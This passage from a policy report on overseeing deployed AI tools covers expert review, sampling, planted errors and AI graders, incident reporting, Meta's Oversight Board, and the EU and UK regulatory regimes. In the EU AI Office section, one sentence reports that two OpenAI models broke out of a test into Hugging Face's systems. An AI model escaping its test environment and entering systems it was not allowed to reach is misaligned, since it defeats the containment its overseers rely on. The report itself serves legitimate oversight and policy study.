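Relins and Birks think the difficulty is more fundamental than carelessness. With an older tool, the officer and the software do different jobs. The software might find a probable match between two faces, and the officer then considers whether the suspect could have been in the city that day, without needing to repeat the face matching. A general-purpose model that writes an intelligence assessment does the officer's own job. To find a mistake in the assessment, the officer has to know the right analysis already or work it out from the documents, and then no longer needs the model's version.

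Well-written AI output makes expert review less reliable. Careful written reasoning is some sign of a sound conclusion when it comes from a human colleague, but less so when it comes from a model. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with 19 models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the techniques that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

The argument is right about some tasks, but it fails wherever a check takes much less work than producing the answer. Relins and Birks themselves accept that people can oversee scores and classifications. Many open-ended outputs also contain parts that are easy to check:

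| What the reviewer checks | What a proper check takes | Is it much quicker than redoing the work? |
|---|---|---|
| A legal citation | Find the case and read the passage | Yes |
| A date taken from a long file, with a page reference | Open the page | Yes |
| Invented claims in a summary with references | Compare each claim with its source | Usually |
| Omissions from a summary of 1,000 documents | Read the documents | No |
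| An opinion on whether a child is at risk | Weigh the evidence again | No |

So the same summary can be easy to check for invented claims but very hard to check for omissions. A buyer can make some of the checking easier by requiring a page reference for every claim. The reviewer must still read the cited page, because Chanda's physicians found that a citation can seem to support a wrong answer.

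Even an easy check does no good if people skip it. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes a lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned for filing briefs that cited nonexistent cases, although looking up a case takes minutes. For a check that mechanical, having the court's software run it on every filing would be safer than relying on each lawyer's diligence.

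An expert can find out whether a tool is good enough by redoing a random sample of its outputs, although the argument also assumes that somebody has to check every one. If a police force produces 10,000 summaries a year, redoing 200 takes 2% of the work of redoing them all and gives a fair estimate of how often the tool fails. Sampling doesn't correct mistakes in the other 9,800, so it suits uses where the force can tolerate a known error rate. For a decision to remove a child from a family, someone should do the whole analysis, and the force should not expect the tool to save much time.

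Relins and Birks would answer that nobody has agreed what a good analysis looks like, so the expert's version isn't a proper standard for comparison. That objection is fair, but the agency can partly address it by having two experts redo each sampled case separately. If the experts differ from each other as much as the model differs from them, the comparison can't show that the model is worse, and the experts need clearer criteria before they judge anyone's work.

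### Getting more from each expert

The easiest way to make expert review more reliable is to ask better questions. If a form asks "Is this tool safe?", each reviewer has to decide what "safe" means. For referral summaries, the form could instead ask which omission would do the most harm, who would notice it, how soon, and what happens when that person is away. Reviewers should answer each question before giving an overall verdict, so that their first impression doesn't influence every answer. In the 1950s, Kahneman had interviewers in the Israeli army score recruits on six traits, one at a time. The scores predicted soldiers' performance better than the general impressions interviewers had relied on before.

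A second review is most useful when the second reviewer doesn't know the first one's verdict, because knowing it may make the second opinion less independent. Few agencies can afford to review every case twice, but they could get a second review of cases where the first reviewer was unsure and of a small random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed because confident reviewers can be wrong.

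Planted errors show how many mistakes reviewers catch. Airports routinely use software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans of real bags and then tells the screener that the weapon was not real. An AI overseer could plant summaries with a known omission in the reviewers' queue, much as the Pakistani trial planted wrong advice.

If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors, the measured catch rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. With ten reviewers and 200 planted errors, the margin for the group shrinks to about six points either way. If the group catches 70% of planted errors and has found 70 real ones, the agency can estimate that about 30 real errors got through. This estimate is sound only if the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. The agency also has to remove every planted summary before it reaches a specialist.

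AI can also help the reviewer, but asking it for a verdict invites the deference seen in the trials. It would be more useful to ask it to list everything in the original letter that the summary leaves out, so that the reviewer can judge whether each item matters. Part of the search for omissions then becomes a quick check. The list should come from a different model from the one that wrote the summary, since the same model may miss the same detail twice, though even two different models may share a weakness.

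Experts can also write the test and leave the scoring to an AI. For OpenAI's 2025 HealthBench test, 262 physicians wrote criteria for good answers to medical questions, and an AI model then checked thousands of answers against them. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a similar method for AI agents, called "Human-on-the-Bridge". An expert sets the goals, the scoring rules and any special traps in advance. Software then puts the agent through long, hostile conversations, and several AI "jurors" score the record and vote again if they disagree. Bousetouane's own company makes the product, so a buyer should compare the jurors' verdicts with those of its own experts.

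Such comparisons have given encouraging results for some tasks. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 and human experts choose the better of two chatbot answers. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. But guessing would produce 50% agreement, and choosing the better answer is different from finding a dangerous error. Bousetouane notes findings that AI judges favour longer answers and answers like their own. In the AI institutes' multilingual tests, agreement between the AI judge and people varied widely by language, so an agency has to measure agreement separately for each language and type of case.

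Once agreement looks good, showing people only the cases on which two AI graders disagree saves a lot of time, but nobody sees the mistakes that both graders make. If 500 of 10,000 summaries have an important omission and each grader misses 20% of these, up to 100 of the flawed summaries could go unnoticed.

| | Bad summaries on which the graders disagree | Bad summaries that both graders pass |
|---|---|---|
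| Unrelated misses | 160 | 20 |
| Shared blind spot, as in the earlier table | 89 | 56 |

When graders tend to miss the same errors, they disagree less often, so reviewers have less work and more errors get through. A manager who tracks only the number of disagreements would think that things had improved. People should therefore also read a random sample of the cases on which the graders agree. This also helps reviewers remember what an ordinary case looks like, which they may forget if they see only disputed ones. Green points out that automating part of a job can weaken the skills people need for the rest of it.

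### Review time saved and errors missed

The efficiency dilemma is that AI saves review time only to the extent that people review less, and the less they review, the fewer of its mistakes they catch. AI doesn't always save time, either. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model took a median of 519 seconds per case and scored 76%, while those without took 565 seconds and scored 74%. Neither difference was statistically significant. In a later trial of patient-care decisions, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer.

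In the 2024 trial, the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial in which doctors did better with AI, whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own, but did not clearly beat the AI alone. These results do not by themselves justify removing the physician, because the written cases already contained the relevant facts. Someone had asked the patient the right questions and recorded the answers. Much of the value of local review comes from that earlier step, when a person finds out something that is not in the file.

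Breast cancer screening provides the best evidence that an overseer can save time without missing more. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, compared this with a method in which an AI first scored each scan for risk. The highest-risk scans then went to two radiologists and the rest to one. With the AI, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. Cancers that appeared between screenings, which include those the screening missed, were no more common with the AI (1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76).

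Screening has advantages that most case review lacks. The task is narrow, and at least one radiologist still looked at every scan. A biopsy or a later diagnosis also shows who was right, whereas few agencies would ever learn that they had approved the wrong police tool.

Where such evidence is missing, an overseer can at least put a price on the choice. Suppose a hospital produces 10,000 referral summaries a year. Comparing a summary carefully with its letter takes six minutes and catches 90% of important omissions. A quick look takes one minute and catches 30%. The quick look saves about 833 hours a year at either of the two hospitals:

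| | Important omissions | Missed after careful comparison | Missed after a quick look | Hours saved for each extra omission missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-language hospital | 200 | 20 | 140 | 7 |
| Bilingual hospital | 500 | 50 | 350 | 2.8 |

A manager might accept the quick look at the first hospital if most omissions cause only a phone call to the family doctor. At the bilingual hospital, the quick look saves the same amount of time but does two and a half times as much damage, mostly to second-language patients. Carefully comparing only their 3,000 letters would take 300 hours, and a quick look at the other 7,000 would take 117. The hospital would then miss about 134 omissions instead of 350, in well under half the time it would take to compare every letter carefully.

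## How decisions on individual cases become shared rules

When staff at the bilingual hospital compare summaries with letters, they protect their own patients, but other hospitals don't learn about the omissions. Expert review costs much less per hospital if others can reuse the findings. Suppose experts carry out thirty reviews for €30,000 and work out why a model keeps dropping the same kind of detail. They then develop a test for that fault for another €20,000. If 600 hospitals rely on the test, the reviews and the test together cost each hospital about €83. A hospital that investigated alone would pay the full €30,000 for the reviews.

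Decisions on individual cases become shared rules in four steps. Somebody records the case in enough detail for a stranger to understand it, and somebody classifies it so that others can find similar cases. Then somebody compares those cases to see what they have in common. Finally, an authorised body changes a rule or test that applies everywhere.

### Local freedom in exchange for reporting

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011) describe a whole system of government built on this kind of learning, which they call experimentalist governance. It runs in a cycle:

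1. Central and local bodies, together with outside groups that have a stake in the matter, set broad goals and provisional ways of measuring progress.
2. Local bodies pursue the goals in their own way.
3. In return for that freedom, they report their results regularly, and their peers compare them with the results of other methods.
4. The participants revise the goals, measures and procedures in the light of the comparison, and the cycle starts again.

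For referral summaries, the goal might be that no patient waits longer because a summary left something out, with omissions per hundred letters as the provisional measure. One hospital has a nurse read every original letter, another requires page references, and a third uses summaries in only one language. If the hospital with the nurse has the fewest delayed patients despite a typical omission rate, the agency might start measuring delays instead.

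In the earlier models of delegation, each hospital had a right answer and knew it. Sabel and Zeitlin's *Experimentalist governance* deals with problems where people can't set precise goals in advance and have to discover them as they work. General-purpose AI fits this description quite well.

The best-known success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. At first it required only that rich countries halve their use of the main group, CFCs. Committees of technical experts then reviewed each use, such as solvents, foams and refrigeration, and reported where substitutes worked. Governments tightened the schedule several times, but let makers of asthma inhalers keep using CFCs until they had an alternative. Oman Observer's *Governance for a healthy economy* describes how Sabel and the political scientist David Victor base their case for experimentalism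 on this treaty, and notes that the ozone layer is on course for full recovery.

Fossum calls experimentalist governance a useful description of policymaking in complex and diverse political systems, but critically examines its "micro-foundations" (its account of why people would behave as the theory needs them to) and its relation to ordinary top-down government. The ozone treaty shows why both matter. It banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that stayed outside, which gave governments a reason to join besides wanting to learn from one another. A hospital that expects its peers to study its failures has a reason to report only its successes, so an agency would probably need a similar threat, such as barring hospitals that don't report from using the tool.

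### Review meetings for clinical AI failures

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality meetings to learn from deaths and complications without blaming anyone. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose similar meetings for errors and near misses that involve AI. Clinicians would meet with specialists in health IT, patient safety and hospital operations, and a pharmacist or another specialist would join when needed. The group would be independent of the tool's developers and suppliers and would report to the hospital's safety or quality committee. It would have the authority to assign corrective actions, each with a named owner and a deadline.

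The clinician who reports a case fills in only what a clinician can know: the tool's input and output, what a safe output would have been, what the user did, and what harm followed or could have followed. An investigator then adds the model version, settings and logs, and records whether the hospital had approved this use and whether its monitoring should have caught the error. If the supplier can't or won't provide the logs, the review goes ahead without them, and the group can treat the missing logs as a weakness the hospital needs to fix.

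One of the paper's examples concerns a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis who asks for more methotrexate, "daily" as printed on the pill bottle. Patients with this disease normally take the drug once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. The AI model recommended the daily refill. The group would classify the case in four parts:

| Part | In this case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The old records gave no frequency, and the bottle said "daily" |
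| Mechanism | The model trusted the bottle and did not recognise a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | It recommended a dose that could have poisoned the patient if the doctor had accepted it |
| Corrective action | Software checks how often the patient is to take methotrexate, and a pharmacist reviews high-risk refills |

Keeping the parts separate makes cases easier to compare. A hospital that filed this case under "methotrexate" would find other methotrexate errors. If it also recorded the mechanism, it could find cases in which a model relied on a wrong label on another drug, which the methotrexate check would miss.

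Mui and colleagues say much less about how findings would reach other hospitals. They mention anonymised case reports, registries and shared classifications, but nobody in their scheme has the job of changing a national test. The evidence for the scheme is also limited so far. Two clinicians classified five cases and agreed on all 20 parts, but both had co-written the paper, and the cases were illustrations made by prompting AI models. Strangers at different hospitals, working from incomplete notes, would presumably agree less often. Mui and colleagues call for trials in real hospitals.

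### What voluntary reports can and can't show

A review meeting covers the cases of one hospital, which are too few to reveal a pattern in rare errors, such as an allergy mix-up that happens once in 10,000 letters. Across 600 hospitals with 3,000 letters a year each, that mix-up would happen about 180 times a year. Even if staff reported only one case in twenty, a shared system would receive about nine reports a year, enough to show that the error recurs.

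ECRI, an American patient-safety non-profit, has collected reports of faulty medical equipment since 1972. In August 2026 it extended its network to AI (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Reporting is free, confidential and voluntary, whereas some AI laws require incident reports. According to ECRI, its clinicians and engineers investigate every submission and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they send manufacturers, healthcare providers and regulators a hazard report with recommendations, but ECRI can't force any of them to act.

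The network will receive only errors that somebody noticed. ECRI also surveyed 124 people, mostly managers responsible for quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. In 9% of responses, an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. This small survey is weak evidence of how often AI fails. But if more than a third of the people whose job is safety can't tell whether they have seen an AI error, many errors will go unreported even where everyone is willing to report.

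ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* lists the failure to recognise and report harm among its main patient-safety concerns for 2026. 24x7's *AI in Diagnosis, Rural Care Gaps, Preventable Diseases* adds that a culture of blame discourages healthcare workers from speaking up.

When staff differ in their willingness to report, the safer hospital can produce more reports. Suppose the one-language hospital has 200 important omissions a year and its staff report 10% of them, while the bilingual hospital has 500 and its staff, who are busier, report 2%. The agency receives 20 reports from the safer hospital and 10 from the more dangerous one. If it responds by inspecting the hospital with more reports, it also teaches the staff there to report less.

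Reports therefore help the agency discover that a kind of error exists, but they are a poor measure of how common it is. To measure that, the agency has to use random samples, such as the 200 letters in each language. The people reading the samples can learn from the reports what to look for.

### Precedent from a few chosen cases

An overseer can also choose a small number of cases, examine them thoroughly and publish its reasons, so that each decision becomes a precedent for similar cases. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set up the Oversight Board to do this for its decisions on what people may post. The Board took its first cases in October 2020. Meta must follow the Board's ruling on each post it reviews. The Board also recommends changes to Meta's general rules, which Meta must respond to within 60 days but may reject.

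The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals, according to its *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* (2025). Most people who disagree with Meta never appeal to the Board. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, the company removed millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and it estimated that one or two in ten of these removals were mistakes. At two million removals a day, one in ten would mean 200,000 mistakes daily. So the Board corrects almost none of Meta's mistakes directly, and nearly all of its effect has to come through the general rules.

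A decision on one case sometimes changes how similar cases are handled. In one early case, Meta's software had removed a post about the symptoms of breast cancer. After the Oversight Board objected, Meta built software that was better at recognising such posts. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* reports that over 28 days in 2023, this software sent human reviewers 1,000 posts that Meta would otherwise simply have removed.

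That report also says Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. This figure is probably too high, because the Board's annual report gives almost the same share, 74% of 317, but includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does.

Even a recommendation that Meta has adopted may change little. After a case from Brazil, the Oversight Board asked Meta in 2023 for a framework, including published measures, to judge how well it protects elections. Meta announced in June 2025 that it had one. In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) complained of "recurring enforcement failures" before elections, including mistaken action against the American protest account "No Kings" and the advertising accounts of Brazil's president. It also said that Meta still published no measures of whether its enforcement works. A body that turns cases into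 rules should count how often the original error recurs, because more of its recommendations can be adopted without anything improving for users.

The Board is still expanding its work. Two cases in September, about faked images or recordings of a Scottish councillor and a Muslim campaigner, produced nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The Board has also begun to review bans on whole accounts. Its first ruling on these raised "due process concerns" (Bell, 2026, *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*). On 2 December the Board took up the ban of an Instagram account whose only content was a profile picture of Romanian fascist leaders.

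Meta has funded its Oversight Board through 2027 with an irrevocable trust, but no other platform has joined. Outside opinion is mixed. Despite its title, Douek's *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy* (2024) credits the Board with real independence and meaningful reforms. Platformer's *Where Meta's biggest experiment in governance went wrong* found that after five years "few are satisfied with the result".

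The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) explains that the Board can't hear every appeal, so it looks for cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. This is a sensible way to find bad rules, but it means the share of decisions the Board overturns doesn't show how often Meta is wrong.

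An overseer would not necessarily learn more by hearing far more cases. Appeals Centre Europe settles large numbers of disputes between users and platforms. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) says that in the vast majority of its cases about suspended accounts, the platforms did not provide the content it needed for an independent review. The centre can process such cases but can learn little from them. An AI overseer would have the same trouble with a supplier that withheld its logs.

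### From a missed referral to a new test item

In another invented case, a family doctor writes to the bilingual hospital in the second language about a man with back pain. Doctors who write in that language usually begin with the patient's family and work and put the findings at the end. In the last line, the doctor mentions that the man is losing feeling in both legs, which needs urgent treatment. The model leaves that line out, the specialist books a routine appointment, and the man has permanent nerve damage by the time he is seen.

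Eight things have to happen before this case can improve the national test.

| What has to happen | How the lesson can get lost |
|---|---|
| A specialist connects the injury with the summary | Nobody reopens the letter, and the delay looks like an ordinary waiting list |
| Somebody reports it | Staff fear blame or aren't sure that the AI was at fault |
| The hospital saves the letter, the summary and the model version | The supplier holds the logs or has already replaced the model |
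| The review group finds the cause | The group decides that the specialist should have been more careful, and stops there |
| The hospital shares the case | Its lawyers or its contract with the supplier forbid it |
| The agency matches it with similar cases | One hospital files such cases under "omission" and another under "delayed treatment" |
| The agency writes new test letters | The letters lack the feature that made the model fail |
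| The new result changes what hospitals may do | The new letters disappear into a national average |

If the lesson has an 80% chance of passing each step, only about one case in six gets through all eight. But the same fault will usually harm patients elsewhere too, and with twenty such cases at different hospitals, there is a 97% chance that at least one gets through. This assumes the cases fail for unrelated reasons. If every hospital has signed the same supplier contract, which forbids sharing, all twenty will get stuck at the same step.

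Confidentiality is hard to deal with because it limits what other hospitals can learn from a case but also helps staff speak openly. Mui and colleagues point out that American law can protect the records of a review meeting if the hospital holds the meeting within a recognised patient-safety system. A patient's lawyer then can't use what staff say. But the same law limits who can see records that identify people, so other hospitals usually get a version without names and with few details.

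The details a hospital leaves out to protect a patient may be what made the case instructive. The hospital might report only that "a summary omitted loss of feeling in the legs". The agency then writes a test letter in the main language, with that symptom in the first paragraph, and every model passes, including the one that left the symptom out of the original summary.

The agency could discover this mistake by running its new letters on the version of the model that harmed the patient. If that version passes them all, the letters don't reproduce the failure. The agency should then write pairs of letters that differ in only one respect, such as the language or the position of the symptom, until it finds what makes the model drop the line. This is possible only if the supplier keeps old versions available for some time after replacing them, which a buyer can require in the contract.

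The hospital can also choose more carefully what to remove. It can change the man's age, job and dates, which had nothing to do with the failure, but it should keep the language and the order of the letter. If so few families speak the language that naming it would identify him, the agency's test writers could read the full case in confidence and publish only the invented letters.

Even a good set of letters can have no effect if the agency just adds it to the old test. Suppose it adds 100 new letters to the original 50,000, and the model leaves out the symptom in every new one. The overall rate rises only from 2.1 to 2.3 omissions per hundred letters, still below the limit of three, so the new letters need their own pass mark. The agency should also keep some of them secret, or a developer may train the model to handle those particular letters without fixing the underlying fault.

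### When a precedent outlives its reasons

A rule based on real cases can still take as little account of context as one an official invented. Meta keeps banks of images that its reviewers have found to break the rules, and software removes every further copy, so one reviewer's decision can affect many posts. In 2022 the Board dealt with a cartoon about police violence in Colombia that a reviewer had added to a bank by mistake. The software kept removing it, no matter who posted it. At the Board's urging, Meta now looks for sudden rises in wrongly matched content and removes the image responsible from the bank.

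The Arabic word *shaheed*, loosely translated as "martyr", caused trouble for longer. Meta treated the word as praise whenever it appeared near the name of someone on the company's list of dangerous people. No doubt it sometimes was praise, but people also use the word in news and in mourning. Under this rule, *shaheed* led to more removals worldwide than any other single word. After the Board's advice in 2024, Meta gave up the blanket ban, and daily posts with the word and more than 50,000 views rose by 19.5%, by the Oversight Board's own count. (Events in the Middle East may account for some of the rise.)

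An exception can become a general rule in the same way. During the Iranian protests of 2022, the Board decided that a slogan literally meaning "death to Khamenei" was political rhetoric, closer to "down with Khamenei", and Meta agreed to allow it in the context of the protests. If Meta's reviewers remembered only that the slogan was allowed, they might also allow it in a post by someone planning an attack. A precedent is safer to reuse when the conditions for applying it are recorded with it.

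In the referral example, suppose the agency responds to the man's injury by ordering hospitals to compare every second-language summary carefully with its letter. As long as the model leaves something important out of 12% of these summaries, the comparisons are well worth the 300 hours a year they take the bilingual hospital. A later version of the model might reduce the rate to 2%, the same as in the main language. The order could still remain in force, because the people who remember the case may have left by then and officials are reluctant to relax a safety rule.

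The agency can make this decision easier by writing the reason for the order and the condition for ending it into the order itself. For example, the order could lapse at any hospital whose second-language letters pass the agency's 200-letter check. If the model changes, the order would apply again until the hospital has repeated the check. A model with a true error rate of 2% would pass about nine times in ten.

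## How current AI laws and proposals divide central and local work

An agency needs legal power to give such an order, and it needs to know what happens in hospitals for the order to suit them. AI laws differ widely on both points. The table compares six arrangements. Its last row covers the three main bills before the US Congress in December 2026, none of which is law.

| Arrangement | Writes the standard | Tests | Sees the system in use | Can stop it | Hears a challenge |
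|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose models | EU lawmakers, plus a voluntary code of practice | Developer; the AI Office can evaluate too | Companies that build on the model, and deployers | European Commission | EU Court of Justice |
| EU: most other AI systems | EU lawmakers and European standards bodies | Usually the developer | Deployer | National authority | National courts |
| United Kingdom | Sector regulators | AISI for frontier models, suppliers for products | Deployers and sector regulators | Sector regulator | Courts and tribunals |
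| India | Ministries and sector regulators | A national institute with partners, and suppliers | Deployers and sector regulators | Sector regulator | Courts and tribunals |
| Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois | Each developer, in a published framework | Developer, with outside audits in Illinois from 2028 | Deployers, who have no role in these laws | Mainly the developer; states rely on disclosure and fines | State courts |
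| Bills in Congress | Mostly a new federal regulator | Developer and federal evaluators | Deployers, with little role in the bills | Federal regulator | Federal courts |

The people who test the most capable models rarely see them used in a hospital or police station, and few of these laws and proposals require those who do to report back.

### Europe's AI Office and the national authorities

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems mainly by use. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels of risk. The Act bans nine practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour. High-risk uses include sorting job applications, marking exams, credit scoring and safety components in robot-assisted surgery. Some other systems, such as chatbots, only need a notice that people are dealing with AI, and the rest are subject to few new requirements.

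Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, developers assess their own systems. Outside assessors known as notified bodies examine some biometric systems, as well as AI in products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices. National authorities can investigate a system once it is on sale and order its withdrawal.

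General-purpose models have separate rules, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces. The office had been talking to developers about how they handle risk since August 2025, but it could not compel them to act until 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how the office can now demand documents, evaluate a model with access to the source code, and order a company to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would exceed €9 billion.

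Two cases show why the office needed these powers. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026), the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU learned of this from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

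The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). By late November the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

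Few people do this work, though sources differ slightly on the number. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the evaluation unit has 36 staff. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, cites a Commission official who counted 145 people in the whole office, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, counted more than 40 in the safety unit, most with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

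By any of these counts, the unit has little more than one person for each company that received a request. Stationing inspectors at only five companies would take 98 people by the earlier calculation, even with shared specialists. The Commission has asked for 38 more posts in the 2027 budget, and Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that wants active enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That is a reasonable way to set priorities for risks such as cyberattacks, but it doesn't help a hospital whose problem comes from an ordinary model that handles one language badly.

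### What the Digital Omnibus delayed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament had approved it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed several duties:

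| Duty | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, exams and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| At least one national "sandbox", where developers test systems under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

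The Commission first proposed tying the dates for the high-risk rules to the readiness of technical standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The bans already in force and the rules for general-purpose models kept their original dates.

The delay covers deployers as well as developers. Organisations that use a high-risk system will have to monitor it, have competent people oversee it and report serious incidents. For many of the listed uses, public bodies will also have to assess the system's effect on people's rights before using it. They must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups it will affect, what harm could follow and who will oversee it, and then send the results to the national authority. Research ethics boards had to learn to ask similar questions. The EU has therefore postponed the part of the Act that would give authorities the most information about local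 context.

Many systems will be exempt for longer. A supplier that lawfully put a high-risk system on the market before the new date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it changes the design significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives suppliers a reason to launch early. It will also cause arguments over tools built on general-purpose models, because a supplier can replace the model without changing anything the user sees.

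The official reason for the delay is that neither the technical standards nor many national authorities were ready. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes more cosmetic than real, since they only gave the EU more time. The extra time is useful if the standards arrive. A hospital can't check a tool against a standard that doesn't exist, but it could already have described its patients and workflow without one.

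The Omnibus does make one local check easier. Deployers may now, in exceptional cases, use sensitive data such as people's ethnic origin to find and correct bias. They may do this only if other data, including synthetic data, would be inadequate, and they must delete the sensitive data afterwards. A police force could use such data to check whether summaries describe one ethnic group more harshly than another, though the law doesn't require it to.

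### Did supervision move to Brussels?

The original AI Act already gave the AI Office a role when the same company developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Omnibus makes the office the only supervisor in such cases. It extends this sole supervision to systems whose developer belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer, and to AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities continue to supervise AI in regulated products and critical infrastructure, most systems that police, border agencies and banks provide, and systems for the administration of justice.

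For the referral tool, the supervisor therefore depends on who sells it:

| Seller of the referral tool | Supervisor of the seller | Supervisor of the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| The company that developed the model | AI Office | National authority |
| An unrelated firm that built the tool on that model | National authority | National authority |
| Either of them, if the tool is part of a regulated medical device | National authority | National authority |

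In the second case, the AI Office still supervises the developer of the underlying model. Christoph sees central enforcement as a way to avoid the problems of European data protection law, which 27 national authorities with unequal resources have applied slowly and inconsistently. Central enforcement does have that advantage for the models themselves. But the hospital remains under national supervision, so in the first case, a national authority that finds a fault there has to ask Brussels to act against the seller.

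The authority must give well-founded reasons to suspect that the seller has broken the Act and send them through its country's single contact point. The AI Office then has up to four months to say whether it will act. At 500 important omissions a year, the bilingual hospital's tool would produce about 167 more in that time. The hospital can stop using the tool at once, but other hospitals may hear nothing in the meantime. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of a contact point by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites.

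The central and national authorities have ways to work together. The AI Office can borrow national experts, appoint outside ones and ask a national authority to inspect a company on its behalf. It must notify a country's authority before it takes a system off that country's market. Its inspectors can enter business premises only within the EU, which limits them when a developer keeps its staff and computers in California.

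A harder problem is that the bilingual hospital's finding may not show that anyone has broken a rule. The Act's high-risk list covers emergency triage but doesn't mention summarising letters, and whether the tool counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its supplier declares. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes separate channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on a model, all for reporting suspected infringements. A hospital that finds that a lawful tool omits six times as much in one language as in the other has no obvious place to send the result.

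Information from the developer also reaches the hospital indirectly. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to the companies that build on them, and those companies decide how much of it to put in a manual. Europe has no duty to pass on which languages and conditions the central tests covered, and no place for deployers to report when their own languages or conditions are different.

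### Britain's institute and its sector regulators

Britain has no general AI law. Under a 2023 government policy, existing regulators apply shared principles such as safety and fairness in their own fields. For example, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency covers medical devices, and the Financial Conduct Authority covers banks and insurers. The government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers.

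The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, argued in *Under the radar?* (2024) that testing a model in a laboratory isn't enough to establish that products built on it are safe. It called for context-specific evaluations that take account of the people a system affects and how they use it. Sector regulators would have to be involved because they know what harm looks like in their field and have legal powers that AISI lacks. AISI has technical experts whom few regulators could afford to hire.

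Since then the central institute has moved further from that idea. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute (AISI) and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications rather than on bias. This suits AISI's strengths, since a model's ability to break into a network is much the same in Leeds and London. But AISI is now even less likely to examine how a model treats patients who speak different languages.

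Sector regulators have done more. In 2024 the MHRA started the AI Airlock, a scheme to work with makers of AI medical devices on problems that existing rules handle badly. The following year it set up a national commission to advise on regulating AI in healthcare. Such work is uneven because not every field has a regulator with the money and interest to do it. Relins and Birks propose a national body because policing has no equivalent of the MHRA.

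In England, two National Health Service standards older than today's AI models already provide a useful link between suppliers of health software and the hospitals that use it. Both require safety cases. The manufacturer assesses the product's hazards, and the hospital assesses the hazards of using it there, with a qualified clinician in charge. The bilingual hospital's safety case would be the right place to record that specialists judge urgency from the summary alone.

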